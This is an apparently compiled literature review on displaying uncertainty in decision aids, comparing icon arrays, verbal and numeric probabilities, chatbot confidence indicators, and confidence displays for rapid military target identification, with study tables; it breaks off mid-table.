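An icon array is a grid of small pictures in which the proportion that are coloured shows the probability. A 60% risk might appear as 60 orange squares among 100. The array contains the same information as the phrase "60 in 100", so any difference in people's decisions must come from the format.

*Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, by Matzen, Howell and colleagues, compared numbers and pictures in a game about wildfires. Players saw the risk that a cabin would burn and decided whether to evacuate. The payments matched those in the power-cut game of Fygenson and colleagues, so evacuating was the better choice above a 35% risk.

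In the first experiment, 50 players saw risks from 10% to 90% as frequencies and as icon arrays of different designs. They evacuated more often when they saw arrays than when they saw frequencies, mainly at intermediate risks. With 100 icons, scattering the coloured ones at random increased evacuations further. Players took about two seconds per decision, which was too little time to count scattered icons, and Matzen and colleagues think the players overestimated the risk.

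A second experiment with 48 people used risks just above and below the round numbers. When the icons were in order, 25% of players evacuated at a risk of 38–39%, and 42% evacuated at a risk of 41–42%, where the extra icons started a new row. When the icons were scattered, 60% evacuated at a risk of 41–42%. Across both experiments, only four of the 98 players kept the same threshold in every format.

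The scattered icons made people more cautious, which improved decisions at 41% because the best choice was to evacuate. The same effect at 25% would make decisions worse. The game didn't specify the source of the risk estimate, so it provides little evidence about how people treat advice from a machine compared with advice from a human.

The scattered squares closely resemble the random mesh from the combat identification experiments. If soldiers also overestimate the proportion of scattered cells, a mesh could make them readier to fire than the equivalent percentage would. Neyedli and colleagues compared the mesh with a pie, not with a number, so their results don't rule this out.

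### Where words still have an advantage

A number can imply more knowledge than anybody has. An aid may compute 83% for a figure in a city where nobody has tested the aid, and "probable" gives a more accurate impression of how reliable that estimate is. Many professionals who prefer words give this reason. But a word hides a miscalibrated estimate without correcting it. A numerical range such as 65–95% also conveys imprecision, and it shows every reader the same limits.

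Words also make it obvious that something is uncertain, which people sometimes miss in a graphic. In one study, many people thought a bracket showing the uncertainty in a temperature forecast showed the day's high and low. A soldier who has forgotten the training could similarly mistake a disc that is four-fifths red for a battery gauge, but is unlikely to misunderstand "probably" in that way.

Words do better in some experiments on decisions than in the experiments on translation. *Preference and Belief* (1991) describes a study in which people put a cash value on gambles, with the odds shown as numbers, shaded parts of a circle or words. The prices were about the same in all three formats, so vague wording did not deter people. But similar average prices could hide large disagreements. If one person reads "likely" as 60% and another reads it as 85%, their average is about 73%.

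González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992), in *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, found a benefit to using words. Six human analysts estimated the chances of various events in words and in numbers, and 60 other people chose between lotteries based on those events and bid for them. People often choose one lottery but bid more for the other, which is inconsistent. The participants did this significantly less often when the estimates were in words than when they were in numbers.

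Numbers are better when somebody has to calculate. Suppose an aid gives a 70% chance that each of two vehicles is hostile, and the two identities are independent. The chance that both are hostile is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A commander told only that each is "likely" to be hostile has no rule for combining the two words into "about even". Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) studied averaging and multiplication of this kind in four experiments, reported in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*. Dhami and colleagues cite this work as evidence that analysts guess when given verbal probabilities and are less accurate as a result. A rule such as "fire only above 83%" also needs a number, or at least a word whose boundary is at 83%.

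A machine could avoid some of the disagreement by learning what its user means by each word. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) proposed a method in which each human analyst picks a small set of words and assigns values to them before using them. A decision aid could instead ask each operator what the words mean and choose its wording to suit. For the same level of confidence, it would show operator A "very likely" and operator B "probable". This would not work over a radio or on a screen that the two share. The avalanche forecasters' readings also suggest that what an operator means by a word might shift between a training range and a patrol where enemies are rare.

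## How do people read confidence labels and percentages from AI models?

An aid that identifies radar contacts usually calculates a single confidence value, and the designer only has to decide how to show it. A large language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's answers, can produce several confidence values for the same answer. These values often differ, so the designer also has to choose which one to show.

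### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier, which picks from a fixed list of answers, gives each answer a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. If "enemy" gets a raw score of 2.2 and "friend" gets 0, the usual conversion (e raised to each score, divided by the sum of those results) gives "enemy" 90%. If training had produced scores twice as large, "enemy" would still win, but with 99%. Two classifiers can therefore be right equally often and show very different confidence. Engineers can correct this by testing the model on cases with known answers and rescaling its scores so that the percentages match how often it is right.

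The closest thing a language model has to a confidence score is the probability it gives to each piece of text as it writes. This probability measures how predictable the wording is, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. For example, a model that could equally well write "Canberra" or "the city of Canberra" gives each phrase a low probability, although both name the same capital.

Another method is to ask the same question ten times and count how many answers agree in meaning. Eight answers of Canberra and two of Sydney would give Canberra a confidence of 80%. This removes the problem of wording, but it takes ten times the computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

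The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask it for a percentage. This works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities are unavailable to outsiders, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. But *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal probabilities in 30 models and found only a weak association on average. Models with extra training to follow instructions, as chatbots have, often stated higher confidence and were worse calibrated.

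A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the percentage it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that tracked quite accurately whether an answer was right but was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the stated percentage. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

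### A precise figure from a poor score

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model estimated its probability of success on each problem and then attempted them. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87.

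| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

Someone who took these figures literally would expect about 54 solutions. The model found nine.

A number such as "82%" hides this problem because it looks like a measurement. Even a corrected figure would be too precise with two digits here, since three successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

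These were forecasts of whether a model would solve a problem, which is harder to predict than whether an answer already on the screen is right. The selection also made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that picks the problems with the highest estimates tends to pick those where it has overestimated its chances.

The percentages were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more, and 7% of the rest. A mathematician could sensibly start with the highest-rated problems without taking the percentages literally. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly finds that people can make better decisions when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

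Some models do much better on ordinary questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing among four choices while always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five models scored worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly always stated either about 25% or at least 80%, so displaying its confidence as a percentage would suggest fine distinctions that it rarely made.

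A percentage may also depend more on which model gives it than on whether the answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging the age of an answer's author. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models. If a user sees 90% from one chatbot and 70% from another, the gap may therefore reflect only the confidence levels each model usually gives.

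### Four meanings of 85%

Even a perfectly calibrated percentage helps only if people know what it is a percentage of. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, for an hour each and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. The mock-ups showed the chatbot's confidence as a label, as a percentage (85% or 30%), or through the wording of the answer.

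They understood the percentage in at least four ways. The last column shows what each reading would sensibly lead someone to do.

| What "85% confident" might mean | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would be costly |
| 85% of the answer is right | Look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer matches the source it cites | Ask whether the source is any good |
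| The system has already checked the answer | Don't check |

Only the first reading matches the intended meaning of this kind of confidence. The last is the most dangerous, because users take a figure that means 15 answers in 100 are wrong as a reason not to check for errors. Several people switched between readings during a single interview, so designers can't assume that each user has one fixed interpretation.

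Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague unless the chatbot explained how it had arrived at them. Interviewees were much more forgiving of a right answer marked with low confidence than of a wrong one marked with high confidence. One said that after such a wrong answer they would "probably not use AI again".

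Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common methods of checking an answer, and they were more likely to search online or look at the sources.

### One screenshot each

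The experiment that followed had 5,151 participants, all American adults who used AI. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. In it, the chatbot gave either a right or a wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

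Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of five:

- a small label reading "high" or "low" confidence, with a "Learn more" link
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with confident or hedged wording, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

Participants rated how accurate they thought the answer was, from 1 to 5.

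| Comparison | Average rated accuracy |
|---|---|
| High confidence against low confidence | 3.77 against 3.62 |
| Right answer against wrong answer | 3.78 against 3.63 |
| Source icons against percentage | 3.79 against 3.66 (not statistically significant) |

Showing high rather than low confidence raised people's accuracy ratings very slightly. If you picked one person who saw high confidence and one who saw low confidence, the first would give the higher rating about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Whether the answer was actually correct had an equally small effect. The two effects added together, so people rated a wrong answer marked "high" about as accurate as a right answer marked "low".

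People also rated low-confidence answers well above the middle of the scale, even though 30%, taken literally, means that the answer is probably wrong. There was no sign that the percentage made people more sensitive than the label did to the difference between high and low confidence.

Before they learned whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly less with percentages than with labels or source icons, by about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. This could partly reflect the numbers chosen, because 85% may sound less impressive than "high", and 30% may sound worse than "low". A comparison using 97% and 60% might have favoured percentages. The bubble also made a slightly worse impression than the small label, although both gave the same information. The label's "Learn more" link may have helped.

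The differences between formats vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

Overall, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be better for chatbots that provide information. I would be careful with that advice if the aim is good decisions, because an indicator that always understates confidence leads people to reject good answers. Some of the larger fall also occurs because people who start with more trust can lose more of it.

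The experiment measured only impressions. Participants did not have to act on an answer, such as by watering a plant or taking a dose, or choose between using it and looking it up. They had little reason to study the indicator, so its effect might be larger when something depends on the answer. An increase in trust is also not a benefit in itself if it is the same for right and wrong answers.

### When people have to decide

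In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether an AI model had answered a question about a photograph correctly. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation but not the photograph, so they had to rely on the text, much as a blind user would.

The researchers scored each explanation in two ways. Visual fidelity is the share of its claims about the picture that a second model confirms. Contrastiveness measures how far the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. In one example, the model said that a photograph showed noon. The second model confirmed half of the explanation's claims, giving a fidelity of 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98 but also supported "afternoon", the right answer, at 0.72 and "morning" at 0.01, so its contrastiveness was 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two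 scores gives about 29%, which gives a user clear reason to doubt the explanation even though it sounds convincing.

On one set of questions, showing this product raised the accuracy of people's judgements by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. It also cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Both figures exclude people who answered "unsure". Showing a random number instead did not help in this way, so the improvement came from the information in the score. Renaming the number, for example from "visual fidelity" to "AI confidence", made almost no difference.

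He and colleagues then replaced the numbers with descriptions that listed which visual details the second model had confirmed, or which other answers the explanation also supported. Descriptions worked somewhat better than numbers for visual fidelity but worse for contrastiveness. The two formats also differed in content, because people can see where the problem is from a list of unconfirmed details but not from a number. But a list of plausible alternatives may leave people unsure how much each one should count.

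The quality of the score seems to have mattered more than its presentation. When He and colleagues showed different scores under the same label, calibration error accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. But they compared only a few kinds of score, and the scores also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

An earlier experiment on skin cancer screening found less benefit from calibration. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that showing calibrated instead of uncalibrated confidence did not significantly improve reliance, but that expressing calibrated confidence as a frequency, such as 8 in 10, may help people adjust their reliance and hold less stubbornly to their first opinion. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, present the frequency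 result as a benefit. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, call the evidence for frequencies inconclusive, which fits the original wording better.

Markus and colleagues compared numbers with categories. Their 104 participants answered ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. The decimal group chose correctly 92% of the time and the traffic-light group 91%, and both reported similar workloads.

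The AI ranked the wrong reply first for two of the emails, and the formats had opposite effects on them.

| Email | Wrong reply, ranked first | Right reply, ranked second | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Ninth | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the sixth email, the red light probably led people to dismiss the correct reply. In the ninth, the two yellow lights hid the small difference that favoured the wrong reply, so people had to read both. If so, whether categories helped depended on where the boundaries between them fell. This explanation is only plausible, because the emails also differed in difficulty and the groups differed on another email that the AI had ranked correctly.

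Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no gain in accuracy from three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from the model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlights on uncertain words.

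| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 65% |

People agreed with the AI's answer significantly more often when doubtful words were highlighted, but the differences in correct decisions were not significant. Highlighting those words may have made the rest of the answer look more reliable. People who saw scores for the reasoning steps searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34% for those who did not, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The interviewees similarly took confidence as proof that an answer had been verified.

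The researchers deliberately used typical confidence scores, which are often overconfident, so their result shows the effect of displaying the scores that models commonly provide. Better scores in the same bar might have helped, as He and colleagues' scores did.

### When the model hedges

A chatbot can also express doubt within its answer. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The two phrases express much the same doubt, as "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" did in the medical example.

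In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models to answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. Separately, they showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up themselves.

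| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the other two. Rathi and colleagues call it overreliance risk, but it doesn't show that people relied too much. Someone who accepted every strongly worded English answer would score 11% on this measure and be right 89% of the time, which may be sensible if looking things up is slow. The calculation also combines exam questions with geography questions, on which the model's error rate could be different.

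Strong wording is a better sign of accuracy in some models than in others. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right on about 81% of the English questions overall and 89% of those it answered in strong terms. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 59% and 62%, so its strongly worded answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall.

More hedging doesn't necessarily make people more careful. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Readers have good reason to discount "I think" in a language where it is a normal way to speak.

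Rathi and colleagues also note that models rarely express confidence unless asked, and that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. When a model leaves out its confidence, people tend to treat its answer as a confident one.

A general warning is a poor substitute for confidence labels because it doesn't show which answers are doubtful. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the chatbot.

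### What design guidelines recommend

Zhao and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* that systems must tell users when a prediction is uncertain or based on incomplete data, and that doing so reduces over-reliance. Results from Villavicencio and colleagues show that telling users is not always enough to reduce it.

Google's *People + AI Guidebook* describes grouping confidence into categories such as high, medium and low, and warns that users need to understand probability to interpret percentages. It also advises designers to make clear what users should do at each level. Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* recommend turning confidence into suggestions that people can act on, but allow numbers where people expect statistics, as in weather forecasts.

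Some evidence supports avoiding raw statistics. Rollwagen and colleagues found that nurses and shift planners often misread the ranges around staffing forecasts, and that the ranges made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not when it comes from misreading the ranges.

The evidence for categories is weaker. Warren and colleagues found that people trusted labels slightly more than percentages, which doesn't show that they made better decisions. Markus and colleagues found that each format helped with a different email. Turning an inaccurate score into a category also doesn't make it accurate. The model solved fewer than a quarter of the geometry problems rated at 75% or more, so labeling them "high confidence" would have been misleading, though "more promising than the others" would have been accurate.

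Suggested actions avoid the problem of what a percentage means, but they require the designer to know how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as having to check the answer, checking is worthwhile when confidence is below 95%. If it is four times as bad, checking is worthwhile only below 75%. An answer with 85% confidence should therefore come with advice to check it if it concerns a drug dose, but perhaps not if it concerns a snake plant. Warren and colleagues included advice to double-check in their hedged answers, but always alongside source icons, so their experiment can't show the effect of the advice alone.

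Showing the evidence for an answer has somewhat better support. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly wanted a short excerpt from the source beside the claim it supports, which they could check without opening a link.

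## Which formats work when there are only seconds to decide?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can take a minute to read the source, but a soldier facing an approaching figure may have only two or three seconds. Reading a confidence display during that time means looking away from the figure. A format that people read accurately at a desk could therefore fail on the street because it takes too long to read.

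### Four steps in a rapid decision

To use a confidence display, a person has to notice it, read it, combine it with their own view of the target, and act. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) divides map decisions similarly, into retrieving information, weighing the options and applying a decision strategy. It cites a survey of 86 articles on displaying uncertainty, in which studies of how accurately people retrieve information outnumbered studies of how well they decide by about ten to one.

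Small differences in reading time matter when the total is short. Suppose a soldier has three seconds and needs half a second to find the display. At the reading speeds of Price's students, a pie chart with a numeral beside it would leave 0.9 seconds to identify the figure in view and decide whether to fire, compared with 0.5 seconds for a pie chart alone. A trained soldier might read faster.

The table gives the likely effect of each format on the four steps.

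| Format | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pie with a numeral | Reading is about 0.4 seconds faster than with a pie alone | Measured, with students |
| Ring that changes colour with confidence | The whole task takes no longer than with a plain ring | Measured, with volunteers searching for coloured dots |
| Confidence inside the target symbol | Noticing is faster because there is only one place to look, and combining may be easier | Inferred |
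| Faded or blurred icon | Noticing is slower at low confidence | Inferred from the lower contrast |
| Row of dots | Reading is slower if the user counts them | Inferred |
| Moving bar or dots | Reading is slower because the user has to watch for a moment | Inferred |
| Likelihood word | Reading is fast, but combining is harder when the decision depends on an exact threshold | Inferred |
| Details on hover | Noticing and reading are slower because the user has to move a pointer | Inferred |

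### Soldiers and an approaching figure

Gardony and colleagues came closest to testing confidence displays at realistic speed. They recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. They excluded four for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data, and three because eye tracking suggested they were drowsy.

Each soldier judged figures under three conditions: with the plain box alone, with the filling bar, and with the row of ten dots. The clearest figures wore only a friendly or an enemy camouflage pattern, while the hardest wore a mixture of 51% one and 49% the other. Soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

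The time pressure came from game elements instead of a countdown. Soldiers could see their points on the screen, and each trial had a 0.5% chance of ending early, with an enemy shooting or a friend disappearing. The soldiers responded in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the team's previous experiment.

The bar and the dots changed ten times a second, a technique taken from hypothetical outcome plots. These plots show uncertainty by flicking through a series of possible values, so a jumpier display suggests a less certain aid. The simulated aid became more accurate and more certain as the figure approached.

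Such a display shows about 33 values in 3.3 seconds, and a soldier who is also watching a figure and several windows will miss many of them. Chung and Wark concluded in a review for Australia's DST Group that animated displays of uncertainty were generally less effective than static ones in decision tasks. The movement may therefore have slowed reading, but the experiment had no static version for comparison.

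Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, though they had expected both to reduce errors and the dots to do best. Soldiers misjudged about 48% of the hardest figures and 27% of the clearest, and about 40% of those that started far away and 30% of those that started nearer. The 48% is an average across all three conditions, so the displays can't have helped much with the hardest figures.

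The displays seemed to change how soldiers judged distant figures in clear camouflage. With the plain box, soldiers were wrong less often when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friendly", as would be expected if they wanted strong evidence before calling someone an enemy. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. With the bar or the dots, the difference disappeared, which they interpret as greater trust in the aid when the target is hard to see.

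The first two columns of numbers below are the published error rates for these distant, clearly marked figures. The last two are calculated from those rates, assuming that half of the figures were enemies.

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong | Enemies called "enemy" | Friends called "enemy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 18% | 38% | 45% | 10% |
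| Bar | 39% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| Dots | 33% | 37% | 58% | 29% |

The bias disappeared because "enemy" answers became less accurate, while "friendly" answers stayed about the same. On these figures, soldiers with the dots would have recognised 13 more of every 100 enemies but mistaken 19 more of every 100 friends for enemies. Their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 1.2 to 0.8. Removing the bias in this way would make matters worse even if shooting a friend were no worse than sparing an enemy.

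The rise in wrong "enemy" answers is a warning sign but not an established effect. For the bar, the published 95% interval for these answers is 1% to 22%, which excludes the published average of 39%. The same interval appears in the row for nearby figures with the plain box, where it fits the average of 10%, so it may have been copied into the wrong row. The published difference between the two kinds of answers with the bar is zero, which agrees with the 39%. The entry for the dots looks sound, but its interval of 20% to 47% overlaps heavily with the plain box's 6% to 34%.

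If the rise is real, timing might explain it. A person walking briskly covers about six metres in 3.3 seconds, so a figure that started 75 metres away would still be nearly 70 metres away when the average soldier answered. By then the aid had shown only its earliest and least accurate estimates, so the better ones that came later couldn't have helped much.

### Maps with a deadline

Experiments with maps have tested deadlines more directly. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020), 34 volunteers acted as rescue-helicopter pilots and chose among six landing sites in the mountains, considering the slope and the distance to cables, ski lifts and the injured person. On half of the maps, black dots covered areas where the true slope might differ from the map by more than five degrees. Half of the volunteers had 25 seconds per map, with a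 countdown on the screen, and the others had no time limit.

| Group and map | Average time | Correct choices | Chose the gentler but more distant site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-second limit, no dots | 16.9 s | 90% | 31% |
| 25-second limit, dots | 16.9 s | 86% | 65% |
| No limit, no dots | 26.4 s | 91% | 31% |
| No limit, dots | 30.6 s | 90% | 59% |

Neither the dots nor the deadline had a significant effect on accuracy. But the dots roughly doubled how often people chose the gentler, more distant site, with or without the deadline. People without a deadline took about four seconds longer when a map had dots, while those with a deadline took no longer. This is good evidence that people can act on signs of uncertainty under a deadline, although 17 seconds is still far more than a soldier has.

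The researchers counted both sites as correct, so the accuracy score could not measure the main benefit of the dots. By their own estimate, the nearer site had a one-in-three chance of being too steep when the slope was uncertain. They attribute the preference for the distant site to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. But people don't need to be loss-averse to avoid a one-in-three chance of an unsafe landing, especially after being told to put safety first.

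The score also left out decisions that people failed to make in time. After the first map, which the researchers treated as practice, the group with the deadline made 233 of 255 possible decisions, and 88% of these were right. Counting the missed deadlines as failures lowers the figure to about 80%, compared with 91% for the group without a deadline. So the deadline hurt performance, even though volunteers didn't report feeling more stressed by it.

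The main experiment used only one format, dots, so it compares having uncertainty marks with having none. The researchers had chosen dots after a pilot study in which eleven people, with no time limit, took an average of 34 seconds with dots, 43 with hatched lines and 36 with no marks. The nine-second difference between dots and hatching was of borderline statistical significance, but it would be very large in an emergency.

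In an earlier experiment, as Cheong and colleagues summarise it, people saw the risk from a wildfire as text or on one of five kinds of map and decided whether to stay or leave. When they had enough time and no distractions, they decided about equally well with every format. Under time pressure, they did best with maps that used a spectrum of hues. According to *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, these maps led to more accurate judgements than text, simple borders, shades of one colour or transparency.

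This is the most direct evidence that the choice of format matters more when time is short. A likely reason is that people can recognise a hue by itself but have to compare a shade with others to read it. The shape-and-colour icons in the flight-simulator thesis had the same advantage over degraded ones. However, MacEachren's participants found hue one of the least natural signs of uncertainty. If the explanation is right, a display for rapid decisions should use levels that people can easily tell apart, even if they have to learn what the levels mean.

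Hue would be harder to use on a target symbol than on the wildfire maps, which could use the whole spectrum for risk. Standard military symbols already use blue for friendly, red for hostile, green for neutral and yellow for unknown. A designer could show confidence in a ring around the symbol, but avoiding those four colours would leave few hues that are easy to tell apart.

Slower reading is not always harmful when people have time, but a soldier with three seconds to decide can't benefit from a format that works by slowing people down. In the flood experiment by Cheong and colleagues, 58 students with no time limit each planned 48 routes through a flooded city, using maps that showed the risk of a blocked road with six kinds of symbol. With the symbols they liked less, they tended to take longer and choose safer routes, perhaps because harder maps made them pay closer attention. The effect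 was small. Average risk differed by about three percentage points between the safest and riskiest formats, and the symbols made no significant overall difference to how often a route stayed open.

Formats can also change how readily people act. In three experiments by Matzen, Howell and colleagues (*Transparent Risks*, 2024), people were less likely to evacuate from a wildfire when a map showed the risk than when text did. They were least likely to when the map used transparency. Adding bold borders between the risk levels reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The wildfire experiment by Cheong and others also found more evacuations with text, but only among people without time pressure, so this difference may not carry over to urgent decisions.

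*Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tracked the eyes of 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand. Some maps combined all the hazards into zones from low to high, while others outlined each hazard separately. The combined zones could lead people to look at the map less, feel more threatened and make more cautious decisions under pressure. More cautious decisions are not necessarily better, and looking less might mean either that people understood the zones quickly or that a general impression of danger was enough for them.

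### Military studies that allowed minutes

Several military experiments on displaying uncertainty gave people far more than a few seconds. In *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000), 28 US Marines studied a battlefield map for five minutes and then drew from memory where enemy units might be six hours later. Some maps showed the likely movements as text, dotted arrows or outlined areas. Others didn't show them, so the Marines had to work them out.

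Marines remembered the direction of movement better with arrows or outlined areas than with text, and the distance better with arrows than with text. No format improved their memory of the exact future position. The reported tests appear to use 72 data points from 28 people, which suggests that they counted several answers from the same person as independent and so overstated the certainty of the differences. The experiment also measured memory after five minutes, which may not show how quickly people can read a format.

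In a second experiment, St. John and colleagues gave 120 Marines three written battle problems in which the size of an enemy unit was known, estimated or unknown. The Marines could choose one of two plans or wait for more intelligence. They worked at their own pace and timed themselves. Greater uncertainty had no detectable effect on how long they took to decide, but it made the less experienced half more likely to wait. Marines with more than about two weeks in a command post were unaffected.

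The second experiment used one format for uncertainty throughout, so it doesn't compare formats. But it does suggest that low confidence can delay the final step for inexperienced users. A soldier who waits for a clearer reading may give an enemy time to shoot, though a commander may lose little by waiting for better intelligence.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* compared formats and found that permanent labels worked better than dots that users had to hover over. But the simulated operation paused at decision points while the researchers tested what users understood.

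The pauses probably made hovering look better than it would be in use. If each hover takes a second and a half, checking 20 targets takes 30 seconds. Users have time for that while the scenario is paused, but a user under attack would have to skip most of the targets. Permanent labels don't require hovering, but 20 of them may cover the map. A compromise would be to show labels only for targets near the threshold for action, but the designer would need to know the threshold.

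Riveiro and colleagues allowed a similar amount of time in the air-defence experiment they report in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014). Expert operators had a few minutes to identify an object, so they could return to a display they didn't understand at first.

### How time pressure affects the weighing of advice

Time pressure can also increase the weight people give to an aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people assessed pathology images with advice from an AI. The researchers scored how far each person moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the AI's answer. The average score was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it.

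The increase in reliance is small, and it could be sensible or harmful. People who have less time to look have weaker evidence themselves, so they should rely more on a good aid. In the first worked case, a soldier whose glimpse favoured friend by 3 to 1 needed the aid's confidence to reach 75% before answering "enemy". If a shorter glimpse favoured friend by only 1.5 to 1, that threshold would fall to 60%. Greater reliance is harmful when people follow low-confidence advice as readily as high-confidence advice.

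A confidence display may also slow people down when they should be more careful. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that people diagnosing breast cancer agreed with the AI less often and took slightly longer when it showed low confidence. High confidence did not significantly speed them up. A longer average response time could mean that a display is hard to read or that people are thinking more about doubtful cases. Researchers can tell which by comparing response times at each confidence level, since a display that is hard to read should slow people down at every level, while extra thought should appear mainly at low confidence.

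Researchers also need to separate the time people spend searching from the time they spend deciding. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality overlay that placed information in the scene with a small flat map. People took longer with the overlay, but the pattern changed when the researchers subtracted the time needed to find at least two options, so part of the delay came from searching. People also tended to rely too much on the AI's advice with the overlay. Placing information in the scene may therefore not save time if people have to turn their heads to find it, although this is less of a problem when the information is attached to a single target already in view.

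### How much is known about reading speed?

Very few experiments have compared how quickly people read different confidence formats, and none of the studies below did so while a target was approaching.

| Experiment | Time available | Did the format vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and approaching figures | No countdown, 3.3 seconds used on average | Yes |
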